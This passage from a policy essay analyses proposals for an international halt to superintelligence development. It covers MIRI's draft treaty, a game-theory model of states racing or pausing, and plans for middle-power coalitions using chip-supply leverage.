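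MIRI suggests further rewards, such as technical help for poorer members and access to the coalition's computing clusters. The founders would pay for much of the early monitoring, which a small state could hardly afford. States outside the coalition would face import bans on their AI services and limits on raw materials. Researchers who moved abroad to do forbidden work would risk arrest.

If these measures failed, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against a state it had credible evidence was trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try other means, such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member could not annex territory or overthrow the government, and it would have to announce what would make it stop. Other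 members would promise not to retaliate.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents inspections and talks as alternatives to war, with narrow strikes as a last resort. Governments might attack a dangerous project anyway, so stating the conditions for strikes in advance would at least let outsiders know which actions to avoid. But the safeguards are weak against the founders. The council would review an attack only after it began, and because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

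The draft also assumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Karsia, the invented monarchy, might refuse membership and train a large model to run its hospitals. It would have broken no promise, but members could treat the project as a threat to everyone's survival.

Leaving would be hard as well. A member must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it could be attacked if it worked on superintelligence. These terms give the members security, but they might also deter cautious states that would have accepted inspections on a trial basis.

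### Can AI be a common enemy?

Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would open their most valuable laboratories to each other. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals have made comparable sacrifices when they faced a worse enemy. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Britain and the United States fought Nazi Germany alongside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. If Washington and Beijing came to fear superintelligence as much as those rivals feared their common enemies, their own rivalry would matter less. They might also accept large economic losses, as the United States did in the Second World War, which at its peak cost the country more than 40 percent of its yearly output.

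The argument depends on three premises: governments see the threat, they see it in much the same way, and they can defeat it together.

Wartime governments often saw the threat only after it reached them. Stalin made a pact with Hitler in August 1939 and joined the war against Germany when it invaded the Soviet Union nearly two years later. The United States entered the war after the attack on Pearl Harbor. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks, governments can't wait for an equivalent of these attacks. They would have to act on warnings such as the Hugging Face attack, which helped change Amodei's mind but not President Trump's.

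Supporters of a ban think all countries plainly share an interest in one. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) says that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Probably every government would agree, but they would disagree about whether a particular project could do so. A government that trusts its own engineers can support Miotti's principle and still fund the project.

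Even a visible enemy doesn't always unite its neighbours. When Persia invaded Greece, Thebes joined the invaders, and Argos, an old rival of Sparta, stayed out of the war. AI makes agreement even harder because each coalition member could build the thing it is supposed to fight and hope to control it, whereas no Greek city could have created its own Persian empire. MIRI accepts that some powerful actors would be hostile to a halt because they hope for unlimited wealth and power.

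It is also unclear what would count as victory. A war can end when an army surrenders, but a halt might have to last for decades, until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe. The Chinese alliance was already breaking down in January 1941, when Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army while Japan still occupied much of the country. MIRI concedes that one could reasonably call the AI threat unclear, internal or impossible to defeat. It answers that the danger will become clearer, and that people can picture a data centre full of AI geniuses as a hostile foreign country. But a government won't help to fight the geniuses until it accepts that they would be hostile.

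To a state that doubts superintelligence is dangerous, a coalition to halt it would look like the two strongest countries taking control of everyone's chips and claiming a right to bomb whoever refuses. In Walt's terms, the coalition would have great power, the means to attack, and a declared willingness to do so. Its good motives wouldn't reassure the doubting state, because the more sincerely the members feared superintelligence, the more force they would be ready to use.

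The best answer to this objection is that the founders would bind themselves. The nuclear powers kept their bombs under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas the United States and China would have to stop their own most advanced projects. Admitting foreign inspectors to their data centres would be a visible sacrifice and evidence of their sincerity. But the technical body could authorise exceptions to the training limits, subject only to an American or Chinese veto, and sensitive military sites might get lighter inspections. If the founders used those exceptions for themselves, outsiders would have good reason to think the halt was meant to keep everyone else behind.

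### When would stopping serve self-interest?

Two governments might stop pursuing superintelligence even if they remain rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much they would have to fear losing control of AI before they would stop. The paper had not been peer reviewed as of May 2026, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

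The model has two states, each of which either races or pauses. A state gets 1 if it wins safely. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 - W, where W measures how much better winning is than losing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get -C. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A winner that paused is always safe.

If both states make the same choice, the more capable one wins more often. Its chance is

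P = 1 / (1 + e^(-Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If only one state races, the odds that it wins are multiplied by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ.

Take two equally capable states, with σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 3, so that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one races alone, B is 1.5 and its odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, a chance of about 82 percent. The payoffs are then:

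- If both pause, each gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.50.
- A lone racer gets 0.82 × (0.85 - 0.15 × 3) = 0.33.
- Its pausing rival gets 0.18 - 0.82 × 0.15 × 3 = -0.19.
- If both race, each gets 0.5 × 0.85 - 0.15 × 3 = -0.025.

The two states' payoffs form Jervis's Stag Hunt. Neither state wants to break a mutual pause, because its payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. But if each expects the other to race, both will race, because the payoff is then -0.025 for racing and -0.19 for pausing.

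Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, one of four possible "worlds". With the same numbers but different values of C, two equal states can be in three of them:

| World | Cost of catastrophe, C | What the states do |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below about 1.6 | Both race, whatever they expect of each other |
| Trust | About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other, and otherwise both race |
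| Safe Harmony | Above about 8.9 | Both pause, and each would pause even if the other raced |

The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is ahead. Suppose C is still 3, but the leader has an advantage of Δ = 0.2. The leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, so it pauses because it has little to gain by racing. The other state races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. It would join a mutual pause only if C were above about 3.6. A state that is behind therefore has to fear disaster more than the leader does before it will pause.

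The general condition for a state to keep to a mutual pause is

C ≥ W × (1 - p) × (1 - e^(-B)) / 0.15 - 1,

where p is its own chance of winning if both pause. Sharing the benefits would help, because it lowers W. If W fell from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for equal states would drop from about 1.6 to 0.8. Washington and Beijing could therefore make a halt easier by promising now to share whatever safe AI eventually produces, though each would have to believe the promise.

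The model is more favorable to a halt than it first seems, because after both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely, which is why each gets 0.50. Under the MIRI draft's halt, nobody would win, possibly for decades. If governments valued that wait at only 0.2, racing alone at 0.33 would look better, and the mutual pause would break down.

In the model, the two states also agree on C, the severity of a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work, but their formulas show how such differences could matter. Suppose two equal states disagree, and the first thinks C is 3 while the second thinks it is 1. The second will race whatever the first does. The first, knowing this, will race too, unless it thinks C is above 8.9. A superpower that doubts the danger can therefore cause a worried one to race, even if the worried one would gladly have signed a treaty.

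Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising. They point to expert warnings, to polls in which most Americans call AI a risk to humanity, and to the safety institutes that governments founded after Bletchley. But several governments have since dropped the word "safety" from their AI institutes and statements. American polls are also poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Adding more states would probably make a pause less stable, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, and a worldwide halt has to restrain more than two states.

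### A coalition of middle powers

If the superpowers will not stop pursuing superintelligence, other states might try to make them. A middle power cannot win the race itself, but it can ally with a superpower and hope that the superpower keeps control of its AI and then respects the middle power's independence. A late-2025 proposal calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and argues that most middle powers would do better to work together to prevent superintelligence, including in the United States and China. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the plan to Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations.

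Any state could join, and the agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, so no government would have to confront a superpower alone. In 2024, the European Union had roughly 18 percent of output but under 6 percent of the population, while India had nearly 4 percent of output and roughly 18 percent of the population. Together they would narrowly meet both thresholds. Without India, the coalition would need many more large developing countries, but India has already joined the American-led Pax Silica.

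Members would limit their trade in AI chips, software and services with outsiders. If a country went further towards superintelligence outside an agreed system of inspections, the pressure on it would increase:

1. tighter export controls
2. sanctions on particular targets
3. broad trade embargoes
4. complete economic isolation
5. in extreme cases, force, which members would claim as self-defence

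The coalition's members would agree in advance on what would trigger action, and they would act at the same time. A superpower would then know what to expect, and any retaliation would fall on all the members instead of the first one to act. The coalition could adopt inspection rules like those in the MIRI draft, so the two proposals could lead to the same system. As more states joined, each superpower might gain from joining too, since doing so could isolate its rival.

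A 2026 European proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence" relies more on public warnings. States would declare in advance what kind of AI development would make them intervene and how they would escalate, partly to win over analysts and the public in other countries. These warnings are easy to issue, but if a country went ahead with such development, each government would have to decide whether to act against it, even though it might be that government's protector. If the government didn't act, its later warnings would be less believable. The proposal is a version of the sabotage deterrence that Hendrycks and his colleagues describe between great powers, but with weaker states making the threats.

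### Do middle powers have enough leverage?

Middle powers control several parts of the advanced chip supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines; Taiwan has TSMC, which makes processors; and South Korea has SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Leicht agrees that such countries have leverage, though he thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

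The strength of this leverage depends on whether suppliers can replace one another. Making a chip requires the machine, the processor and the memory, so a superpower would have to win over all three suppliers. If each independently had only a 30 percent chance of resisting American pressure, the chance that at least one would hold out is 1 - 0.7³, or about 66 percent. An ordinary embargo, by contrast, could fail if a single seller broke it. If ten countries could each supply the same mineral, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping to the embargo, the chance that all ten would is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. On this reasoning, the coalition should rely on chips rather than general trade sanctions.

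The suppliers' decisions would not be independent, since Washington could press all of them at once. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Micron, an American company, also makes advanced memory. A supply cut would also take time to work, because the superpowers would keep the chips they already had. AI chips typically last only a few years, but developers who thought they were close to superintelligence might not need them for longer.

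The cut would also hurt the United States more than China, which cannot buy ASML's best machines and is already building its own supply chain. A coalition that stopped chips reaching American companies might help China catch up, and Washington would then have a strong argument that its allies were serving its main rival. To press both superpowers equally, the coalition would need much broader sanctions that threatened China's exports of cars, machinery and other goods.

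### How a superpower could split the coalition

Both superpowers would have strong reasons to divide a coalition aimed at them. Political scientist Timothy Crawford argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) that the most effective wedge strategies usually rely on selective accommodation, in which the divider offers concessions to one member or possible member while remaining firm with the others. In 1939, Hitler kept Stalin out of an alliance with Britain and France by offering him territory in eastern Europe. Britain tried to draw Italy away from Germany in the late 1930s, but Germany had more to offer.

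The United States could make attractive offers to members of a middle-power coalition to get them to leave. It could give the Netherlands an exemption from export rules, let South Korean firms build more of its data centres, or promise India early access to new models. With each offer, it would give up much less than it would by stopping American AI development. A government that accepted early would get the best terms, so even members who wanted the coalition to succeed would worry about being the last to leave.

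The United States could make even stronger threats, because Japan, South Korea and most of Europe depend on its military protection, and Taiwan needs its help to deter a Chinese invasion. If South Korea stopped selling memory chips to American companies, it would face the same kind of American pressure that made it give up a nuclear reprocessing plant in the 1970s. Middle powers also run their own AI mostly on American chips, so an embargo they imposed could hurt them too within months.

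The proposal tries to prevent this by making all the members respond together. But the United States can pressure members one at a time, for example with a tariff on German cars or a delayed arms sale to Japan. In an online discussion, one of the proposal's drafters acknowledged this problem and suggested heavy penalties for members that defected. Penalties might hold a large coalition together, but they would discourage states from joining a new one. The drafter thought that members would ultimately need deep conviction. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its people or abolish its independence would be hard to persuade to defect.

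Leicht doubts that governments will have this conviction. He says the plan requires full commitment, offers no way to back out, and greatly rewards defection. Middle powers are short of money and worried about their own standing, and he thinks they won't use their limited influence on behalf of the whole world. He also expects American voters to resent foreigners who try to control the US economy, which could damage support for AI safety in the United States. He wants safety advocates to help middle powers defend themselves against misuse of AI and share in its economic gains.

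His criticism describes today's governments well, and the retreat from safety since 2023 supports it. But the proposal concerns governments that have come to believe superintelligence is an imminent threat to their survival, and for them a costly embargo might be reasonable. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how likely governments are to reach that belief, and whether they would do so in time. Even a convinced government could hope to leave the confrontation to others, since it would benefit from a halt whether or not it had contributed to it.

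The drafters concede that their plan could fail because of timing. A superpower that thinks superintelligence is close, and that it would bring total victory, might put up with complete isolation for a few years. The coalition's only remaining option would then be force against a nuclear-armed state. Economic pressure is more likely to work early, when that victory looks distant and uncertain, but that is also when middle powers are least frightened and least willing to apply it.

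Other advice to middle powers assumes that the superpowers will keep developing advanced AI. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that national AI strategies could give them more control over how they use the technology. Forethought recommends keeping access to frontier models, building factories and robots that powerful AI would need, and, for nuclear-armed states, keeping the ability to retaliate after an attack. It also mentions placing American data centres where others could easily attack them, to hold Washington to a deal. A state that fears domination more than extinction may prefer these policies because they leave it some bargaining power even if superintelligence arrives. They also give it a reason not to join a halt.

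### Which outsiders could defeat a halt?

A state outside the coalition can defeat a halt by building superintelligence itself or by helping someone else build it. The danger from each state depends heavily on which others have already joined.

| State that stays outside | Effect on a US–China halt | Effect on a middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|
| The United States or China | Probably fatal, since it could continue and nobody could safely stop it by force | The coalition expects this at first, but fails if the state holds out long enough |
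| The Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea | Could sell key technology to other outsiders, but depends on trade with both founders | Removes one of the coalition's best ways to apply pressure |
| Russia | Hard to attack because of its nuclear weapons, but has few advanced chips | Could help a superpower survive an embargo with energy and minerals |
| India | Has many engineers and might attract researchers, but would struggle to get chips | Makes the 20 percent population threshold much harder to reach |
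| The UAE or Saudi Arabia | Could use chips it already owns, but is exposed to sanctions and attack | Could host data centres for companies from the superpowers |

One of the smaller states would find it very hard to defeat a US–China halt quickly. The US and China could cut off most of its chip supply and would probably notice a large data centre. A smaller data centre might escape notice, since the MIRI draft describes it as uncertain whether intelligence agencies could find a site with 1,000 advanced chips. At the speed used in the draft, 1,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days but would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶.

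That protection would weaken if algorithms kept improving. At the recent rate, four years of progress would reduce the computation needed to train a given model from 10²⁶ operations to about 10²⁴, which the hidden site could complete in about two weeks. MIRI expects an isolated state to need many years to make up for its lack of chips, since most of the world's researchers would be working under the ban. This seems plausible for North Korea, but less so for Russia or India if either welcomed researchers who had lost their jobs. The founders would then do better to pay those researchers well to work on something else than to rely on threats of arrest. The United States and its partners took this approach with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

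The middle-power coalition has a harder problem because it is least able to punish the states it most needs to stop. Stopping only one of them would not be enough. If the coalition persuaded the United States to halt and China continued, China's leading company would catch up in about six months, according to the draft treaty. The coalition would have to offer each country a way to stop that took effect only if the other stopped too.
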